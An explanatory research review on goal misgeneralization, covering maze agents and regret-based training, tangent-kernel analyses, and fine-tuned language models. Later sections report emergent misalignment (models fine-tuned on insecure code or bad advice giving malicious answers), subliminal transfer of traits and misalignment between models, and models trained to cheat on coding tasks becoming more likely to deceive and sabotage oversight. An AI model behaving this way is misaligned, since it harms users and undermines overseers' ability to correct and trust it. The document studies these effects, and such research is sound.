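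The tree consistently solved the training level. Marton and colleagues read the tree and found that it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to go to the goal. Neural network policies behaved the same way. After the researchers retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, it recognized the goal and walked to it.

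This example is a weaker counterexample than the corridor agent. When the goal or lava moved, the first tree got stuck, so it failed at least partly because it lacked capability. Training also changes which squares the tree checks, so its kernel changes even though its inputs are fixed. Still, the example shows that an agent can learn the wrong rule without building any hidden representation.

### What the objective permits

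The corridor agent earned the full reward by heading for the exit, so training did not favor going for the coin instead. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes this observation as a theorem.

The setting consists of a collection of levels, a true goal and a proxy goal. Returns under the true goal lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy gets a true return more than C below the best possible. Let q be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with β larger than q.

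Training never optimizes perfectly, so the theorem concerns the set of policies whose average training return is within ε of the best possible. If q is no larger than ε, this set includes a policy that pursues the proxy optimally in every level and falls more than βC short in deployment.

The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most q. If 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and C is 0.5, the policy loses on average at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment.

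This argument does not depend on networks or features. It also works for a limited class of agents, provided that the class contains the proxy-following policy. Restricting the class cannot raise the best achievable return, so the proxy-following policy is still within ε of it. Both lazy and rich agents can therefore misgeneralize their goals while approximately maximizing average return.

We can't tell from the theorem which policy in the set training will produce. In the corridor, the fixed kernel determined the policy, but in a deep network the starting kernel, feature learning or both could determine it.

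### Minimizing the worst regret

The proposed alternative is to minimize regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the policy's return there. An adversary looks for the mixture of levels on which the policy's average regret is largest, and the policy is trained to minimize this worst case.

If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε is guaranteed an average regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. A policy that follows a proxy can't meet this bound, because the adversary would choose the levels in which the policy fails.

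The same change of objective corrects the corridor agent while its features stay fixed. Suppose an adversary puts the coin opposite the exit in half of the levels. If the weights start at zero, the updates to the exit's weight cancel and those to the coin's weight add up, so the agent learns to follow only the coin.

Fixed features can weaken the guarantee, however. The researchers prove a second version of the result for agents that see only part of a level and so may be unable to do well in all levels. This version covers any restricted set of policies, so it also applies to agents limited by their features. Its guarantee is weaker by the gap between the smallest worst-case regret that any policy in the set can achieve and the smallest regret that any of them can achieve in deployment. If an agent's fixed features barely represent the coin, this gap could be large, and feature learning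 might reduce it.

### Rare exceptions in three kinds of maze

The researchers compared the two objectives in three kinds of randomly generated 13 × 13 mazes. In the first, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and reaching the dish without the cheese ended the episode. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. All the agents were convolutional networks trained with PPO, so their features could change during training.

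Standard training, which samples levels from a fixed distribution, produced misgeneralizing agents in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. The 2% that was enough to prevent misgeneralization in CoinRun would therefore not have been enough in these mazes. In the dish mazes, about 1% was enough. Below the threshold for each type of maze, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and collected a high proxy return in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills.

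The regret-based methods store levels in which the agent has high estimated regret and train the agent on them more often. In the corner mazes, all of them prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method also makes edited copies of stored levels, and it calculated regret from the exact best return in each level. It was robust in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

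Results were worse when the method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts. In the key mazes, high returns are hard to get by chance in distinguishing levels, so the regret estimates were unreliable and the editing method did worse than standard training.

Longer training helped only a little. In the dish mazes with 0.1% distinguishing levels, standard training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. This fits the theorem, since more training should lower ε but can't easily bring it below a very small q.

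Making training harder was not enough by itself. When an adversary looked for levels with low return instead of high regret, about 80% of the levels it stored in the corner mazes were impossible to solve, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

Another experiment is close to a trained version of the corridor agent. In it, the agent observes several grids, called channels, each marking the position of one kind of object. In the main experiments, the cheese had one channel and the dish had six identical ones. When the dish had only one channel, even standard training was fairly robust at small shares. With more dish channels, standard training was much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish, while the regret-based methods did about as well as they had with one.

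In a linear agent, six copies of an input have the same effect as one input that is √6 times as large. A corridor agent with six exit inputs and one coin input, trained to the same 99.3%, would choose the exit over the coin 97.3% of the time. The maze agents were deep networks whose features changed during training, so the match is only qualitative. Still, in these experiments, changing the levels, the objective or the coding of the inputs changed which goal the same kind of network learned, so part of the cause lies outside feature learning.

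### Learning values with a constant kernel

The corridor agent learns directly from its rewards. Most agents also learn a value function, and a constant kernel determines much less for them than for a classifier.

The standard method is temporal-difference learning. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. It compares its old estimate V(s) with a better-informed one:

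δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It then adjusts the weights to move V(s) toward the new estimate. The value of any other state x changes by about ηK(x, s)δ, so this is the training equation again, with −δ in place of the error on a labelled example.

In *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, Agazzi and Lu (2019) prove that this method's estimates converge exponentially fast when α is large and the policy is fixed. If there are finitely many states and the network is flexible enough to fit each state's value independently, the estimates converge to the true values. Otherwise they converge to an approximation. In the simplest version of the method, the error of this approximation is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best estimate the fixed features allow, plus a term that shrinks as α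 grows. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Lazy training can even make learning possible where it would otherwise fail. In a classic one-parameter example, the estimates diverge at α = 1 but converge to a local solution at α = 100. However, a lazy network can represent only what its initial kernel allows. If that kernel tracks the coin poorly, the critic's error in valuing the coin may be a multiple of the unavoidable error, and the actor learns from the critic's estimates.

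The difficulty is that the target, r + γV(s′), contains the network's own estimate. If K is the kernel matrix, D a diagonal matrix of how often the agent visits each state, P the matrix of transition probabilities and V* the true values, the average change is

dV/dt = −K D (I − γP) (V − V*).

With ordinary labels, the kernel matrix is symmetric and the error along each eigenvector shrinks independently. The matrix K D (I − γP) is generally not symmetric, so errors in different patterns can affect one another even if K never changes. Once the agent starts to improve its policy, D, P and V* change with its behaviour, a case Agazzi and Lu leave to later work.

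In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) analyse deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action, trains on batches of stored experience and takes its targets from a frozen earlier copy of itself. They prove that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant in this setting too, and derive the network's exact output after any sequence of batches. They stress that the choice and order of the batches still affect the result. In a gridworld with a key and a door, the loss of their kernel model jumped whenever new experience arrived, then quickly fell back to nearly zero.

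The corridor inputs show how large the effect of order can be. Suppose a critic estimates the reward for going toward the exit. The correct estimate is 1 when the coin is at the exit, with input (3, 1), and 0 when the coin is at the opposite end, with input (3, −1). The kernel is 10 between each input and itself and 8 between the two inputs, so 80% of any correction to one estimate carries over to the other. In the table, both estimates start at zero and each stage continues until its error is gone.

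| Order of training | Estimate with coin at exit (correct: 1) | Estimate with coin opposite (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at exit, then coin opposite | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Coin opposite, then coin at exit | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Both kinds of level together | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The kernel is the same in every row. The second row corresponds to an agent that saw the exceptions early and has seen only ordinary levels since. This agent greatly overvalues the exit when the coin is elsewhere.

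### Data that the agent collects itself

An agent's choices also determine which rewards it receives. Suppose the designers of the corridor agent with 99.3% accuracy now put the coin opposite the exit in 2% of levels. The agent goes toward the coin in only 1.8% of those levels, so it collects such a coin about once in 2,800 episodes.

The change hardly affects the agent's updates. Each level contributes to the average gradient in proportion to P(1 − P), which is close to zero whether the agent is confidently right or confidently wrong. The exceptions push against the exit with a total weight of 0.0004, while the ordinary levels push toward it with a weight of 0.0065, about 18 times as much.

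A classifier with the same weights and inputs would respond very differently. Its labels provide the right answer even when the classifier would not have chosen it, so cross-entropy gives each exception a weight of 0.98. The exceptions have a total weight of 0.020, against 0.007 for the ordinary examples, so the classifier starts to rely less on the exit. Rare exceptions can thus correct a classifier but leave an agent with identical fixed features almost unchanged. Practical algorithms encourage exploration and rescale the learning signal, which may partly explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun.

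This makes it harder to compare lazy and rich agents. If they pursue different goals after training, the reason may be that their features moved by different amounts, or that early differences in behaviour led them to collect different data.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies α in a reinforcement learning agent and then tests which goal the agent pursues. Neither Agazzi and Lu nor St-Arnaud and colleagues tested goals. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since each standard training run in the corner and dish mazes took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

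The agents should start from random weights, so that no earlier training supplies their features. The experimenters can set α using George and colleagues' recipe but, as in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), not add the initial output back. Doing this for both the actor and the critic would make every agent start with all actions equally likely and all values at zero.

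Two common parts of PPO would interfere with this recipe. The Adam optimizer rescales gradients, so the learning rate should fall as 1/α instead of 1/α². PPO implementations also often cap the size of the gradient, and a fixed cap would slow the agents at large α more than the others. Plain gradient descent without a cap would avoid both problems, if it can train the agent.

Testing six values of α between 0.3 and 100 would cover the gap that George and colleagues left between 1 and 100. Each value needs many random seeds, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's goal. To compare agents that have made equal progress, the experiment should use saved copies that earn the same return on new levels with the coin in its usual place.

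At test, the experimenters would move the coin away from the end of the level and off the agent's usual route. They should record three outcomes, as Brown and Young did with pairs of objects: the agent reaches the coin first, it reaches the end first, or it reaches neither in time. They would measure goal misgeneralization as the share of levels where the agent reaches the end first, out of those where it reaches either. Reaching neither counts as a failure of capability.

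The experimenters also have to check that large α kept the kernel fixed. In Agazzi and Lu's proof, the α that guarantees lazy training grows as 1/(1 − γ)², so a value that works for a classifier may be too low for an agent that gives distant rewards much weight (γ near 1). Kernel alignment can measure how much the kernel changed in the actor and the critic separately. The measurements should use the same recorded states for all agents, because otherwise differences in the states they visited could be mistaken for differences in their kernels.

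A second set of runs would train every agent on the same stored experience, to remove the effect of agents collecting their own data. Q-learning suits this better than PPO, which needs data from the current policy. Both sets should include runs with 0%, 1% and 10% exceptions. Without exceptions, the rewards never favour the coin over the end of the level. Including some also lets the experiment test whether agents whose features change during training learn from the exceptions faster.

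If an agent whose alignment stayed near 1 finished the levels but ran past the coin, the corridor result would extend to agents that act from pixels. The trend across the settings of α would test amplification. The main risk is that lazy agents never learn to play from pixels, in which case we would learn nothing about their goals. The dish mazes are a sensible place to start because each kind of object already has its own channel, so even a fixed kernel has usable inputs. The number of dish channels also sets how available the proxy is.

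## Fine-tuned language models: new features or old ones reweighted?

Language models learn in at least two stages. Pretraining teaches them to predict an enormous amount of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights on a much smaller set of examples. If fine-tuning could produce unintended behaviour while leaving the network's features almost unchanged, that would support the prior supply claim.

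### When fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method

A tangent kernel exists at any set of weights, including pretrained weights. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) say that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if it amounts to lazy training from the pretrained weights.

Their theory predicts this for very wide models when the new task resembles pretraining. They studied models that fill in missing words. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". If a wide enough pretrained model already fills the blank correctly, the loss has almost no gradient and the weights hardly need to move. Chizat and colleagues' criterion also suggests lazy training in this case, because its first factor, the distance from the starting output to the labels, is small.

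Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks with RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using 16 or 64 examples per class. With 64 examples per class, the kernel scored 89.2% on film reviews and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. The kernel scored 77.8% and fine-tuning 93.2% on sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon. The kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour on eight.

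The researchers set lenient thresholds for kernel behaviour by hand. The linearized model had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries could be as large as 2. These thresholds are much looser than the alignment near 1 that George and colleagues measured at α = 100.

Fine-tuning can also leave this regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) show in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* how to keep fine-tuning within it by adding a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the starting weights. Their bound on that distance is proportional to (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to the training time t.

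The type of training seems to matter too. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their own linearizations, using the KL divergence between their predictions. For two models fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 0.04 after reinforcement learning on mathematics and 17.9 after supervised training on mathematics and code. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, it never exceeded 0.125. The tangent kernel of a smaller model also changed much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training.

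The two supervised runs in this comparison turned base models into reasoning models, a far bigger change than a few thousand examples of bad advice would require, so they don't show that every supervised run changes the kernel. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the linear approximation began to break down when reinforcement learning on hard problems ran longer. They did not test for unintended behaviour.

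### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

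Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

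Here, as in CoinRun, the training data fit more than one rule. If every example is a medical question with a harmful answer, "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers" fit equally well.

### The general solution and the narrow one

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the broader rule, a result that experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict. They found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on the same direction in their hidden activity. This direction represents the broader rule, and the researchers could use it to control misaligned behaviour.

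They also found a direction for the narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves only on the subject of its training data. To make a model learn this solution, they added a KL divergence loss, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions. Such a penalty can keep misbehaviour narrow only if it limits changes to the model's behaviour on other subjects, which the harmful examples don't constrain.

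The general solution achieved a lower loss, held up better when the researchers perturbed it, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining data. In another summary of the work, Soligo and colleagues call these three metrics preliminary.

None of the three advantages requires the features to change. For example, a linear model's score w · x might measure how harmful its advice is. The first feature is common to all requests for advice, and the second is specific to medicine. Medical questions have the input (3, 1), and other requests have the input (3, 0). The weights start at zero, and training only on medical questions raises the score for those questions to 1.

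| Solution | Weights | Score on medical questions | Score on other questions | Length of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (plain gradient descent) | (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a weight change of length 0.32, the general solution fits the medical questions perfectly, while the narrow one reaches a score of only 0.32. Random noise proportional to the length of the weights adds ten times as much squared error to the narrow solution as to the general one. The general direction affects the score on every request for advice, while the narrow direction affects it only on medical requests. Adding a penalty for any change in the score on non-medical questions makes the narrow solution the only one with zero total loss.

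The general solution spreads so far in this example because the shared feature is three times as large as the medical one. If the sizes were reversed, only 10% of the score would carry over to other questions. In a language model, pretraining would have set those sizes. Fine-tuning may still have changed the real models' features, but the three measures don't show that it did.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using learning-rate schedules that might have led it to a different minimum. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at the same or lower training loss, which fits the finding that the narrow solution is hard to reach.

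The claim that different datasets produce the same direction is less well supported. In one model, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the cosine similarity between such directions averaged 0.77 for medical and financial advice but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The common direction may therefore reflect how similar the datasets look rather than misalignment in general.

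### Were the features already there?

Wang and colleagues looked for the responsible features using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They fitted it to GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text, then looked for directions that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona", controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed their misalignment.

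The first result is more informative because it shows that the original model already turned activity along this direction into malicious answers, so fine-tuning did not have to build that connection. However, the search could not have found a direction that fine-tuning created, because the autoencoder was fitted to pretraining text. The same limitation may apply to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which found that only 7–27% of autoencoder directions changed their activity in four models. Those that became more active included directions for manipulation, sarcasm and role play.

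Nadaf located the relevant directions before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran a 14-billion-parameter model on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in hidden activity defined a small subspace for each of four subjects. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

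Removing the shared subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared subspace to the untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason it prevented broad misalignment.

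Another of Nadaf's experiments comes closest to testing whether the kernel stays fixed. It used the direction of the first training step. A first step on insecure code increased the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions, by about 7% more than a first step on the same code labelled as educational. The first-step effect on each group of questions correlated at 0.77–0.80 with how far the preference later moved. The slope of this relationship hardly changed between steps 20 and 375, as one would expect if the kernel changed little.

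But a first training step on ordinary chat pushed the model further in the misaligned direction than a first step on insecure code did. By the end of training, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The experiment therefore shows that updates on one subject affect answers on others from the start, but it doesn't explain why insecure code caused more misalignment than the educational version in the original study.

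Similarity between questions gives some further support. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's hidden activity. After fine-tuning, answers to more distant questions tended to be less misaligned, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The training equation suggests a similar pattern, because similarity of hidden activity contributes to the tangent kernel. The correlation is probably somewhat overstated, since it comes from the best layer for each combination. For three of the four datasets, the nearby questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

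In Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' models, activity before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions, so the starting representation matters a good deal but does not fully determine the outcome.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues in which rank-one changes, which alter a weight matrix along a single direction, were enough to induce emergent misalignment. A rank-one change can still be large enough to alter the kernel, so low rank is not evidence of lazy training.

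No one appears to have measured the tangent kernel during a run that causes emergent misalignment, or tested whether the linearized model also becomes misaligned. Applying Nguyen and colleagues' comparison to such a run could do both. If the linearized model gave the same malicious answers, reweighting existing features would be enough to explain them. If it learned the bad advice but behaved well on other subjects, the broad misalignment would depend on features that changed during fine-tuning.

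### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reweighting is easier to analyse in subliminal learning, a phenomenon that Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on that data acquires the trait, mainly when it started from the same weights as the teacher. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with a preference for cats. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal 3.1% of the time, and the student did so 91.1% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without this preference did so 2.9% of the time.

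The basic explanation needs only one training step for each model. Let θ₀ be their shared starting weights and L a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes one small step to reduce L, which changes its weights by

Δ = −η_T ∇L(θ₀).

The student then tries to match the teacher's output h on an unrelated input u. To first order, the teacher's output differs from the student's by ∇h(u) · Δ. One step on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

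δ = η (∇h(u) · Δ) ∇h(u).

The effect on the student's trait loss is, again to first order,

∇L(θ₀) · δ = −(η/η_T) (∇h(u) · Δ)².

A square is never negative, so this step cannot make the student less like the teacher in the trait. It makes the student more like the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on h at u. The input u can be unrelated to owls, as long as some of the same weights affect both outputs.

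This argument uses only gradients at the starting weights, so subliminal learning can occur with a constant kernel and without new features. If the student starts from different weights, ∇h(u) · Δ no longer gives the difference between the outputs, and the square disappears.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the student's first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens afterwards. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with 10 of its 13 outputs. The student, shown only random noise, learned to copy the other three, and could then classify digits with 55% accuracy.

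The student's gradient and the gradient for classifying digits pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of only 0.008. When the researchers removed the shared component at each step, accuracy fell to chance (10%), but the student still copied the three outputs just as accurately as before. The transfer therefore came from a very weak first-order effect repeated over many steps.

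In a similar digit experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues obtained 75% accuracy with shared starting weights and about 10% with different ones. Freezing the hidden layers also reduced accuracy to chance. The two sets of outputs have separate last-layer weights and share only the hidden layers, so freezing those layers removes the part of the tangent kernel that connects the outputs. Lazy training would keep that part, so the freezing result does not show that transfer needs new features.

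The argument fits language models less well. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that plain gradient descent failed to transfer traits in these models because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Transfer needed an optimizer such as Adam. Adam rescales the steps, so the effect on the trait loss is no longer a square, and the guarantee that applies to plain gradient descent does not cover Adam.

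Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's prompt acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the teacher's hidden activity, and that the student learns to imitate this vector. Traits transferred when their vectors could already change the original model's preferences, but preferences for four animals whose vectors had no such effect did not transfer. This is good evidence that the student relied on features the original model already had.

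Results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them, also challenge a simple kernel account. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Malladi and colleagues had proved that, in the kernel regime with plain gradient descent, LoRA of high enough rank leaves the kernel almost unchanged, so a lazy model should behave much the same under high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. The student models may not have been lazy, or the optimizer may account for the difference.

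The transferred preference also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the original rate of 9%.

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), a student trained normally on a misaligned teacher's data misbehaved in 29.6% of its answers. A strong KL penalty cut this to 3.6%, but accuracy on the training task fell from 99.9% to 87.6%. A penalty that limited movement only along the trait's direction cut misbehavior to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy.

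### Is this goal misgeneralization?

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a correct specification. In emergent misalignment the training examples are harmful, so one could say the model learned what it was taught and applied it too widely. But no example taught the model to recommend robbing a bank, and the misaligned answers were coherent, so the model had kept its skills. Both descriptions fit the facts, and whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on whether "bad medical advice and nothing else" counts as the specification.

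Researchers also disagree about what spreads beyond the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues describe a persona, which is at least similar to a goal that the model carries into new situations. Li, Dai and colleagues reject this reading. They found that the fine-tuned models' answers became less harmful with distance from the fine-tuning data, but the answers of a model prompted to play an evil character did not. The fine-tuned models' decline in harmfulness looks more like ordinary generalization from similar examples than the pursuit of one goal everywhere.

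Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues raise the possibility that the model has also partly forgotten its safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found just as much emergent misalignment after supervised training in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

Subliminal learning meets the requirement of a correct specification more easily, since copying lists of numbers is harmless. But a model saying it likes cats is weak evidence that it has a goal. Most of these experiments score answers to questions, whereas the CoinRun agent's goal was inferred from where it went. Wang and colleagues came closer to this kind of behavioral evidence with models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models were not broadly misaligned, but they were more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. However, their training had rewarded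 cheating, so the original fault was specification gaming.
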